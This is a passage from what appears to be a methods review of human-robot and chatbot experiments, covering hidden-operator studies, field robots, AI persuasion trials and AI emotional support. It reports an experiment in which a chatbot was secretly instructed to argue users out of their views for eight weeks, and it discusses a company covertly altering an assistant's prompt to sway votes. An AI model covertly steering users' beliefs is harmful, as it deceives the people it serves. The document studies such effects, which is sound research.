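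The remaining 40 personality studies either did not state a method or did not rely on just one. The figures are also hard to compare because the reviews define their categories differently. Baxter and colleagues, for instance, counted some fully scripted robots as autonomous.

The newest review, by Wang and colleagues, found few hidden operators, but it included only robots with language models, which can do much of an operator's work. The low number therefore does not show that the whole field has abandoned hidden operators. Even with these robots, a person held or shared control in 40 of the 86 studies reviewed (37 with mixed control and 3 with a person operating the robot directly). In some of these 40 studies, that person was the participant, who might correct the robot's movements or approve its plans.

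### A session with a hidden operator

Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, describe such a session in detail. Their robot, Furhat, is a mechanical head with a face projected onto a mask. The five operators had performed before, for example in theatre or stand-up comedy, but had little experience with robots. Each practised for an hour and studied a script about three ethical dilemmas, such as whether robots should serve as judges.

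The operator stayed out of sight until the participant was sitting in front of the robot in a soundproof room. The participant read the topics and then talked to the robot for five minutes. In two of the three versions, the operator's screen showed up to four argument buttons, which changed during the conversation, and ten permanent buttons for actions such as agreeing, asking the participant to repeat something or ending the conversation. Each button made the robot say a prepared sentence with a suitable facial expression. The operator could also type a new sentence, but this took time.

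After five minutes, the experimenter tapped the operator on the back as a signal to say goodbye. The participant filled in questionnaires and had two more conversations, supposedly with different robot systems. At the end, the researchers asked the participant whether a person could have been controlling any of the systems. They then revealed the operator, whom the participant could meet.

Reports of such experiments often leave out what the operator did. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviews 54 experiments published from 2001 to 2011 and proposes reporting guidelines. About 91 percent of the experiments restricted what operators could make the robot say or do, but only 11 percent restricted what operators could perceive. Only 3.7 percent reported measuring operators' mistakes, and 5.4 percent reported training operators beforehand. Without this information, readers cannot tell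 how consistently operators treated participants in the same condition.

Lebrun and colleagues followed these guidelines in their cookie experiment, which tested whether unexplained generosity makes people suspicious of a robot, as it does of a person. Their robot, a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid called Nao, stood on a table at a university in New Zealand. It called out to passers-by that it had been eating with friends and had some cookies left over. It offered some people a cookie, and others a cookie and two dollars for eating it.

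The operator sat a few metres away with his back to the robot, looking like a student at work, and watched through the robot's cameras. According to the paper, he was the lead researcher, knew the hypotheses, had practised in a pilot study, and followed a script that the researchers published. He was supposed to trigger each response as fast as he would have reacted himself. When he made a mistake, the researchers left out that participant or added a note to the data.

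Reporting these facts does not remove the weakness it reveals. An operator who expects people to refuse the two dollars might unintentionally give them less time to decide. Someone who did not know the hypothesis could have operated the robot instead, although the coin in its hand would still have revealed the condition. Automating simple responses also helps. In this experiment, a sensor in the robot's hand detected when someone took the coin, and the robot then thanked them automatically.

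### How the operator's equipment changes the conversation

Even a trained operator with a script can produce very different conversations depending on the equipment. Torubarova and colleagues tested this with 25 participants, who each had one conversation through each of three interfaces. With the first, the operator saw silent video and an automatic transcript of the participant's speech. The second added live sound. With both, the operator chose prepared sentences, which the robot spoke in a synthetic voice.

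The third interface was a virtual reality headset with live sound and a view from the robot's position. The operator spoke freely in their own voice, and the robot copied their facial expressions and head movements. Each of the five operators controlled the robot for five participants, which made 75 conversations. The order of the interfaces and topics was random.

| Average result | Transcript and silent video | Live sound and video | Headset |
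|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before the robot answered | 6.70 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 2.27 seconds |
| Changes of speaker in which the robot interrupted | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Participant's speaking time | 93 seconds | 106 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Robot's speaking time | 87 seconds | 111 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Overall rating of the robot (1–5) | 2.78 | 3.29 | 3.83 |

The comparison between the first two interfaces is the most informative, because they differed only in whether the operator could hear the participant. Live sound cut the average wait by four seconds and raised the robot's rating by half a point, even though operators chose from the same prepared sentences. Operators said that without sound they had trouble timing their answers and had to cope with errors in the transcript.

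The headset changed the voice, the face, the camera and the choice of words all at once, so the researchers cannot tell which of these improved the ratings. It also made the operator easier to detect. When asked, 42 percent of participants thought a person had controlled this version, and about half of those mentioned the human voice. Some of the higher ratings may therefore reflect how people feel about talking to a person.

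Operators differed in which interface they preferred. On average they found the headset the most demanding, and several struggled to remember the arguments without buttons. One felt more comfortable when they could not hear the participants, but suspected that participants preferred the headset. Five operators are too few to measure how much such differences affect the conversations. The study does show that a robot could take three times as long to answer in one laboratory as in another, even if both use the same robot and topics. A report on a hidden-operator study should therefore describe what the operator saw and heard, and give the robot's average response time.

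### The dispute over hidden operators

In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that people with severe motor disabilities would control by looking at objects. The software had not been written yet, so a hidden operator did its job. The researchers wanted to know which tasks people would use the arm for and how long they could be expected to look at an object to select it. Disabled people, their families and medical professionals answered an online survey, but the people who tried the physical arm had no motor impairments, so their results may not apply to the intended users.

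Another argument for hidden operators is that manual control makes an experiment easier to repeat. Erich and colleagues, who found this argument in one of the studies they reviewed, accept it for basic research on how people react to robots. They reject it for research on whether a robot would be useful in society, because no experimenter would be there to operate the robot in ordinary use.

An operator who controls a robot from a good script may be more consistent than an unreliable autonomous robot, but is less consistent than a robot with fixed behaviour. Baxter and colleagues warn that the interaction becomes partly one between two people, with the robot as a "mechanical puppet" between them. The operator adapts to each participant, as a human confederate does. The more the robot does by itself, the less the operator's behaviour can vary between participants.

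A hidden operator can also make a robot seem more capable than it is, since people understand speech, jokes and gestures better than robots do. Participants then never experience the misunderstandings that ordinary users would face. Rosén, Billing and colleagues (*Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field*, 2021) add that participants may leave with false expectations and lose trust in robots that later fail to meet them. Telling participants about the operator afterwards should reduce this risk, but Rosén and colleagues note that the field has no standard practice for handling it.

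Letting operators perceive only what the robot would perceive is not a sufficient remedy, as the results with the three interfaces show. Operators who relied on automatic transcripts had to deal with the robot's recognition errors, but they also took almost seven seconds to answer, and software might answer faster. Researchers could instead measure how often a real robot mishears people and have the operator's robot make scripted mistakes at the same rate.

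The objection about hidden errors matters little if the research question is how people would treat a robot that understood them well. But it is decisive if a care home wants to know whether to buy a particular robot, because the residents will have to deal with that robot's mistakes.

### When a language model speaks through the robot

In their 2024 article *Scarecrows in Oz*, Tom Williams and colleagues compare language models used in robot experiments to the scarecrow in *The Wizard of Oz*, who has no brain. In their view, a model can stand in for a part of the robot that researchers have not yet properly developed, as a hidden operator does. According to Torubarova and colleagues' summary of the proposal, these scarecrows are quick and capable but require caution and transparency. By this reasoning, researchers should describe the model's role as carefully as they would describe an operator's.

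The studies reviewed by Wang and colleagues, most of them from 2024 and 2025, divide the work between models and people in several ways. One team replaced the hidden human operator with GPT-3 so that the operator's expectations could not influence the conversation. In another study, an experimenter could approve the model's replies before the robot spoke them. A three-year project with people who had dementia began with a hidden operator and later moved to a robot controlled by GPT.

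Having someone approve each reply protects participants from harmful remarks, but it slows the robot down and gives the experimenter influence over the conversation. An approver who knows the hypothesis may bias it, as an operator can. Researchers can limit this bias by writing rules for rejecting replies and reporting how many were rejected in each condition.

Fully autonomous robots have other problems. Wang and colleagues list delays, inconsistent answers, misunderstood humour and poor reasoning about space and quantities. When several people are present, a robot may not detect whether they are talking to it or to each other. A robot's fluent speech can also lead people to overestimate what its body can do. Some teams reduce delays by combining the language model with fixed rules that control simpler behaviour.

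Delays matter more in speech than in text. Torubarova and colleagues cite research showing that people in ordinary conversation often answer within about 0.2 seconds. Streamed chat replies usually take longer than that to begin, and a robot also needs time to recognize the question and produce speech. A model that seems fast in a chat window may therefore seem hesitant in a robot. Human operators were also slow, taking more than two seconds on average even with the headset.

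As with chatbots, differences in response time can confound a comparison between an autonomous robot and one with a hidden operator unless researchers slow the faster one. Researchers should also record each time a person stepped in to help the autonomous robot, because it was not autonomous in those conversations.

### Physical robots and pictures of robots

Many researchers use photos or videos because they have no robot or want a larger sample. Lebrun and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Li, who examined 39 effects in earlier research. Of these, 79 percent favoured physically present robots and 10 percent favoured robots that were not physically present. This suggests that people usually respond better to a robot in the room, but this count does not show how much better.

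It also doesn't show whether pictures would give the right answer when a researcher compares two conditions. Some studies suggest they can. According to Lebrun and colleagues, earlier researchers found moderate to high agreement between videos and live encounters on how people want a robot to approach them. Others found that text and videos worked fairly well for measuring general attitudes towards robots.

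The cookie experiment tested this directly. On campus, 224 people met the robot or a man, while 466 Americans read about the same offer online, saw a photo and said what they would do. The table shows how many accepted the cookie, as calculated from the published statistical model.

| Who made the offer | Cookie only | Cookie and two dollars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a photo | 26% | 12% | −14 points |
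| Robot in a photo | 53% | 40% | −13 points |
| Man in person | 65% | 24% | −41 points |
| Robot in person | 61% | 30% | −31 points |

The money made people less likely to accept in all four cases, so the effect had the same direction online, with photos, as it did in person. But the online results were misleading about the difference between the robot and the man. Online, the share of people willing to accept a cookie was about 28 percentage points higher for the robot with either offer, while in person there was no significant difference.

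Physical presence may not explain the difference between the online and campus results. The online participants were 38 years old on average and imagined meeting a stranger on a walk, while those on campus were mostly students who met someone of their own age at their own university. More than half of the people who saw the man's photo mentioned not taking food from strangers, compared with about 5 percent of those who met him. To isolate the effect of physical presence, researchers would have to randomly assign people from the same campus to the photo or the live encounter.

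The in-person acceptance rates, about 45 percent for the robot's offers and 44 percent for the man's, also include only people who responded. The researchers counted another 388 people who noticed the robot but ignored it, and only 17 who ignored the man. Counting them as refusals lowers the acceptance rates to about 10 percent for the robot and 38 percent for the man. These lower figures are rough, because some people may not have realized that the robot was talking to them, and some may have passed it more than once.

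### Repeating a study in another place

The human half of the cookie experiment repeated an earlier American study by Vonasch and colleagues. The money reduced acceptance in both studies, online and in person. Without money, 39 percent accepted a cookie in person and 55 percent online in the American study, compared with 65 percent in person and 26 percent online in the later one. The American study thus suggests that people are more willing to accept when they only imagine the offer, and the later study suggests the opposite. The direction of an effect may carry over from one site to another even when the share of people who behave in a certain way does not.

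How much people like a robot can vary greatly with its design, as Riek, Gunes and colleagues point out in an article about making reproducibility a theme of the field's main conference in 2020. If researchers repeat a study with a different robot and don't find the same result, they therefore can't tell whether the original result was unreliable or just doesn't apply to the new robot. A clearer test would first use the same robot, software and script at several sites, and only then change the robot.

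Incomplete reports make even this difficult. Baxter and colleagues checked 96 papers for 14 basic facts about each study, such as the participants' age, the length of the interaction and how researchers controlled the robot. Only 40 papers contained all 14. Five papers on studies with a hidden operator did not use the word "wizard", the usual term for that person.

### Robots in public places

The review by Wang and colleagues included 58 laboratory experiments and 17 field studies. Field studies can show whether people interact with a robot when nobody has asked them to. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed what looked like a delivery robot at three locations on an Australian university campus for a total of 15.5 hours. The robot stopped in front of a puddle with leaves in it, as if unsure whether it could continue. Two lenses on its body then opened, and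 anyone who looked inside could read a request for help on a screen.

One hidden operator drove the robot and opened the lenses. A second listened through a video call and changed the text on the screen, for example to thank someone or ask them to repeat their advice. After someone helped, the first operator drove the robot away and waited before staging the scene again, so that the next passers-by would not have seen the previous interaction.

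People helped the robot on only 29 occasions. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people walked past, so the robot got help roughly once for every 450 passers-by. The rate was once for every 930 on the busy main path and about once for every 200 at the other two locations. A laboratory study would not have shown how rarely passers-by help, because its participants have already agreed to spend time with the robot.

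Yu and colleagues interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot and 21 who had noticed it but left. Of those who left, nine had not realized that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty but did not intervene, for instance because they thought the robot was someone else's property or that they were not qualified to help.

During the study, the researchers added a moving flag and then a beep to attract more attention. At the first location, people helped 8 times in 3.5 hours without the flag and 6 times in 3 hours with it. On the main path, they helped 4 times in 2.5 hours with only the flag and 6 times in 3 hours after the researchers added the beep. These numbers are too small to show whether either change worked, and different people may have been there on different days. Helpers also attracted other helpers, so the 29 occasions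 were not independent.

Operators are harder to hide outdoors. Passers-by spotted them during the pilot, and some people assumed that someone was testing the robot and looked around for whoever was in charge. The public can also interfere with the experiment. In the cookie study, 21 people stole cookies from the robot and 9 touched it without permission, 8 of whom repeatedly pressed its power button. Nobody stole from the man or touched him without permission. When the robot told people to stop, many found it funny and carried on until the experimenters intervened.

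Researchers can still use random assignment in public places. To test the flag, for example, they could decide at random for each half hour whether it moves, and count everyone who passes as well as those who help. They would compare half hours instead of individual people, since people who are there at the same time influence one another. With about two helpers an hour, the test would take many more hours than Yu and colleagues had, and two operators would have to be present throughout.

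## From one assigned chat to everyday influence on beliefs and feelings

People on the Australian campus could ignore the delivery robot, and nearly all did. Users of an ordinary chatbot can also avoid a subject, change it or close the window, but participants in most chatbot experiments would lose their payment if they did. In Costello's conspiracy experiment, for example, participants in the treatment group had to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed.

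Such an experiment measures what a conversation does once it takes place. The effect on everyone who uses a product also depends on how often it takes place:

average effect on all users = share of users reached × average effect on those reached.

If an argument shifts opinion by 12 points but reaches only 5 percent of users, the average shift across all users is 0.6 points. However, researchers can't simply take the size of the shift from an experiment, because ordinary users may respond differently from paid participants.

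| | Short, assigned chat | Ordinary use | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The researcher assigns it | People pick one they like or already have | Users may respond better to a system they chose |
| Topic and moment | The researcher sets both | People raise what is on their minds | Many never raise the topic, and those who do may hold firmer views |
| Leaving | Costs the participant money | Costs nothing | People cut short dull or pushy conversations |
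| Exposure | Usually once | Many times over months | Effects may build up, level off or fade |
| The AI's purpose | Often obvious from the task | A company may hide it | People may resist hidden persuasion less, but it has to stay mild |
| Product | One version | Model, memory and interface change | The result may describe a system that no longer exists |

Some of these differences would make the everyday effect larger and others smaller, so nobody can work out the total by reasoning alone.

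### AI against expert human persuaders

The strongest results on persuasion come from assigned chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it with a persuader and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

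The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. Many later made a second attempt after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

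| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (100-point scale) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead depended on the chat format. It wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. The lead may therefore not carry over to a messaging app, where a stranger who instantly sends 300 words would look odd, or to speech, where nobody can deliver 300 words that quickly.

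The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the chat. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The money was real, but the amount was small and participants had just received it from the researchers.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 from the first three experiments answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

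These experiments are a good guide to what happens when someone agrees to a long text discussion with a stranger. The median policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers note that such conversations are hard to arrange outside a paid survey.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment that compared persuasion in an assigned chat with persuasion in something closer to ordinary use. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 3,160 took part. Participants used a chatbot service the researchers had built, with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. They could also import their preferences from the AI they already used.

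For the first four weeks, all participants got used to the service by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Next eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion (1,422 people) | The chatbot argues against the participant's view on universal basic income when an opening arises | Impressions of autumn |
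| Single open chat (632) | Ordinary chatbot | A chatbot argues against the participant's view on universal basic income |
| Control (1,106) | Ordinary chatbot | Impressions of autumn |

Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs or money. The hidden instruction allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. Participants in all groups earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

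Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued, and the single open chat moved it by 0.36. In an imaginary referendum on one of the questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have moved 1 percent of the vote (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open chat 21 percent. The covert effect on the vote may be zero, but it is clearly far smaller than the effect of the open chat.

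The open chat's effect was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The AI had almost the same effect in the British experiments, although the country, issue and models were different. The American participants were therefore not unusually hard to persuade, so the small covert effect must have come from how the covert persuasion worked.

### Explaining the tenfold gap

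Because participants were randomly assigned to the treatments, the experiment shows convincingly that the open chat had a larger effect. But the two treatments differed in several ways, so it can't show why.

| Difference | Covert persuasion | Single open chat | Evidence on its importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | 60% had a chat that mentioned basic income | Everyone assigned to it was due to have the chat | Adjusting for reach roughly doubles the covert effect |
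| Amount of argument | Median of 54 words on the subject per chat | 212 words | Not varied separately |
| Choice of topic | Participant | Researchers | A side experiment with an assigned topic found a larger effect |
| Time until the questions | Anything from hours to weeks | None | Larger effect after recent openings, but not in a random comparison |
| Visibility of the purpose | Hidden, though some people noticed | Obvious to most | Not varied separately |
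| Familiarity | A service used for three months | A new chatbot inside a survey | Not varied separately |

Reach explains part of the gap. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have had at least one conversation with the intended argument. If the hidden instruction changed opinions only through such conversations, its effect on the people it reached was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

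This is an instrumental-variable estimate, like the one for incivility in the example of the therapist and the troll. It suggests that failing to reach people accounts for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about five unexplained. The estimate is imprecise, but even the upper limit of its confidence interval, 0.14, is well below 0.36.

The amount of argument could explain much of the rest. If persuasion grew in proportion to the number of words on the subject, one covert conversation would move opinion by about 0.36 × 54/212, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error. But other evidence doesn't fit a simple rule that more argument persuades people more. Velez and colleagues used people's chats from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings for persuasion. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third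 0.78, yet covert persuasion had no larger effect on people with more predicted openings.

It is also plausible that the covert effect had faded, since a covert argument might have been weeks old by the final questions, while the open chat ended moments before them. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. However, these people were discussing jobs or money that day, so they may differ from the others. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open chat's effect would have lasted.

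The side experiment on social media comes closest to isolating the effect of topic choice. During the warm-up period, a system prompt told the chatbot to present social media favourably to some participants and to give others a balanced account. All participants were paid to discuss the subject. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.168 standard deviations afterwards and by 0.101 three weeks later. A similar instruction on the same service thus had about five times the effect when the researchers ensured that the conversation took place. The comparison with basic income is only suggestive, though, because the issue and the questions were different.

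After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation about basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60 percent by the end. Ordinary users would probably have had even less exposure, since these participants were paid to chat and had agreed to join a study. But a company could use a model specially trained to persuade, or continue for years.

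A company that tries harder to influence its users also risks being noticed. Even with this mild instruction, the covert group rated the service as slightly more biased (0.12 standard deviations) and was slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11 standard deviations). They did not use it significantly less during the study, but the weekly payment gave them a reason to keep using it that customers would not have.

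### Support from a partner people did or did not choose

A user who asks about a household budget has not asked for a political argument, but someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day has often chosen to, and may have preferred it to a person. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed two experiments around this choice in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*.

Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or with a stranger who was also taking part in the study. About 65 percent of those in the final analysis chose the AI. The researchers then ignored the choice and assigned partners at random. They told each participant whether the partner was the AI or a person, and the two exchanged text messages for five minutes. The human listeners and the AI had the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic.

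| | Talked to AI | Talked to a person | AI's advantage in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had chosen AI | 358 people | 258 people | 1.22 points |
| Had chosen a person | 171 people | 157 people | 0.52 points |

Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it also rated their partner higher for empathy, enjoyment and wanting to continue than those who got a person. The AI had no significant advantage on these three measures among people who had chosen a person. An experiment that assigned partners without first asking for a preference would have reported only the average across both groups. For satisfaction, the AI's advantage was 1.22 points among the 65% who chose the AI and 0.52 points among the 35% who chose a person, which averages to about 1.0 point. That average is too low for the first group and nearly twice the figure for the second.

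The relevant figure depends on the situation. People who open a chatbot because they want to talk to it resemble the participants in the first row. If a helpline replaced its volunteers with an AI, many callers would resemble those in the second. In both rows the comparison is with a stranger, but in everyday life the alternative may be a friend or a therapist.

The experiments can't quite establish that choosing made the difference, although the paper's title suggests it did. The researchers randomly assigned who people talked to, but not which partner they preferred. People who preferred the AI already considered it much less judgmental than a person, and they might have liked it just as much without being offered a choice. A language model rated the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the replies. To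 isolate the effect of choosing, researchers could give a random half of the participants the partner they ask for and assign partners to the rest.

Live matching also complicated the assignment. Participants assigned to a human partner were switched to the AI if no partner became available within three minutes, and more people in the human condition were excluded for technical problems or short chats. Shi and colleagues report that including everyone who had talked to their assigned partner did not substantially change the results.

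The conversation also affected what people wanted next. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 percent said they would choose an AI for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. This held for both groups of choosers. However, people answered straight after the chat and said only what they would do. Researchers need longer studies to find out whether such preferences last. In the steering-vector study, a month of sessions revealed effects on intentions and beliefs that one session had not.

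### A trial and real ChatGPT use side by side

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of feelings and dependence among chatbot users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes that trial and presents it alongside an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use.

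Participants in the trial were asked to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to type, to talk with a neutral-sounding ChatGPT voice or to talk with a more engaging one. They were also randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study and were included in the analysis.

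For the other half, software classified more than 3 million real conversations by emotional content, without a human reading them. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for up to three months, and 4,076 users answered a short survey.

| | Randomized trial | Analysis of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the mode and topic | Researchers, except for the free-topic group | Users |
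| What it can show | Effects of the assigned mode and topic | How common emotional use is, and who engages in it |
| What it can't show | What people do when left alone, or effects on rare heavy users | Whether ChatGPT caused any change |

Voice conversations show why the study needed both usage data and a trial. In a sample of about 400,000 real conversations, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in typed ones, but these data alone could not show whether voice caused the difference. In the trial, where people did not choose the mode, voice users showed no clear increase in such signs. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. This is the most likely explanation, although the trial also differed from ordinary use in other ways. Nearly 70 percent of its participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode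 before, and two-thirds had their topics assigned.

In the real conversations, most heavy voice users rarely or never showed a given sign of emotional use, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. Averages in the trial could easily hide such a minority. Each of the trial's nine combinations of mode and topic had about 109 people, so if one user in a hundred develops a serious dependence, a group would contain about one such person and the average would hardly move. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot reported more loneliness and dependence at the end, but they had chosen how long to use it. People who had socialized less at the start also tended to use it more, so heavy use may be partly a sign of isolation rather than a cause.

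The trial's main comparison of voice and text has a related weakness. At equal amounts of daily use, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage faded with heavier use. But the assigned mode also changed how long people used the chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Five minutes a day was therefore above average in the text group but below average in both voice groups. Comparing people with equal use thus partly undoes the random assignment, as excluding people afterwards does. A comparison of the groups as assigned would include any effect of the extra minutes.

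The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialized less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Shi and colleagues later used the same trial to see whether the shift in preferences extended beyond a single chat. The table shows how many people said they would choose an AI to talk about personal issues.

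| Assigned topic | At the start | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The increase in the free-choice group is the most relevant to ordinary use, since these people could talk about anything. Comparison with the non-personal group makes it unlikely that the season alone explains the result. But the groups already differed by up to 11 points at the start, which would rarely happen by chance with about 330 people in each. More than 60 percent of the recruits are missing from the analysis, and those who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have been more likely to quit if assigned to do so. The researchers adjusted for the initial preference, but this removes only part of the problem, so the increase for personal topics may be overstated.

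### Whether results hold for other models

By the time researchers publish a result, people have often moved on to a newer model. The best evidence on whether the result still holds comes from experiments that repeat the same procedure with several models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, did this with seven models from four companies and 19,145 participants.

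In the first of two experiments, a chatbot argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour. Comparison groups mostly watched an unrelated video. Another group watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person making the tuition argument.

| Model | Tuition fees: rise in support | Minimum wage: rise in opposition |
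|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Video of a person | 13.5 | not available |

All four models persuaded people on both issues and did better than the video on tuition fees. The differences between models were smaller than the weakest model's lead over the video. Results from any one model would have correctly predicted the direction of the others' effects and roughly predicted their size.

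The effect of one particular prompt was less stable. Half the chatbots were simply told to persuade, and the other half were told to persuade with information. Chen and colleagues used exactly the same information prompt as the earlier British experiments, where it was the most persuasive of eight, about 2 points ahead of a plain one. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. With each of the other three models, the difference was less than 2 points and could be due to chance. The researchers conclude from both experiments together that the prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

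The difference between the two kinds of result makes sense. Nearly any capable model that argues a case gives people reasons to change their minds. But whether one prompt works better than another depends on how each model responds to both, and models differ in what they do without special instructions. Many experiments in this field compare two prompts, such as a warm one and a neutral one, so their results may be of the less stable kind.

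Two other teams repeated an experiment with a second model. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o and then, about six months later, Claude Opus 4.6. Both times, AI support did better mainly among people who had chosen it. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested single open chats about basic income. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, but the margin of error for the difference is about as large as the difference itself.

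The four-week trial has had no comparable replication. Its findings on loneliness and dependence come from one company's product, with the configuration and safeguards it had at the time. Fang and colleagues warn that other companies may have optimized their models for different kinds of interaction. Companion apps are an obvious example, and more than 70 percent of participants had never used one.

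### Judging whether a result will transfer

The studies above suggest that researchers who want to apply a result to ordinary use should first define the target setting precisely. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the company behind a popular assistant could shift votes on a pension reform by secretly changing the assistant's system prompt. The target is everyone who uses the assistant during the three months before the vote, compared with the same people under the present prompt. If the regulator is instead worried about a campaign that openly debates with voters by text message, the target is people who reply to such messages. An assigned chat resembles the second setting much more than the first.

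The next step is to list the differences between the study and the target, using the first table of this section, and to look for existing evidence on each. Reach comes first because it can make the other differences almost irrelevant. The company's records could show how many users mention pensions or retirement at all. Tests on stored messages are less reliable. When Velez and colleagues tried their final instructions on 100 opening messages from real participants, the chatbot raised basic income in 30 percent of conversations when arguing for it and 23 percent when arguing against it, compared with about 3.4 percent in the main experiment. The test messages came from weeks in which people had been paid for tasks such as researching economic data, which may have given the chatbot more openings than usual.

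Researchers should then vary the most important remaining differences inside one study. For the pension question, they could let people use the assistant for a month and randomly decide three things:

- whether participants are paid to discuss pensions or can talk about anything;
- whether the assistant adds one or two sentences of argument or makes a full case;
- whether the final questions come on the last day or three weeks later.

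Each combination needs a comparison group whose assistant does not argue. Suppose a full argument moves opinion by 12 points when the topic is assigned and the questions follow at once. If the shift falls to 3 points with brief arguments, and to 1 point when people also choose their own topics, then length matters a great deal on assigned topics, and free choice removes most of the remaining shift. Comparing the covert and open groups in the American experiment could not show this, because everything changed between them at the same time.

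If people would normally choose the system themselves, researchers can ask participants whether they want it before assigning it, and report results separately for those who did and those who did not. They can also include at least two models and check whether the difference between conditions is in the same direction for each. Replaying the original opening messages to a newer model tests only the model's behaviour, not how people would respond to it.

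Everyday effects may be so small that studies need to be very large to detect them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 13,600 people in each. Velez and colleagues needed far fewer because they adjusted for earlier answers, including six measures of each person's opinion taken before the covert persuasion began. This cut the uncertainty roughly in half, about as much as quadrupling the number of participants would. Asking the main question several times before the treatment costs much less than recruiting that many more people, but it may make participants wonder why the subject keeps coming up.

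Researchers cannot vary some differences, such as years of use or the loss of a close friend during the study, so they should state these limits in their claims. The four-week trial, for example, supports claims about American adults who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month and kept it up, a group that excludes most of the people who signed up.

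## From trials of AI help to results in real work and care

Many people use an AI as an adviser or assistant. The important outcome is then how well they do with its help, such as whether a patient recognizes an emergency or a programmer finishes sooner. Researchers gather evidence on this at three levels.

| Level | How it works | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
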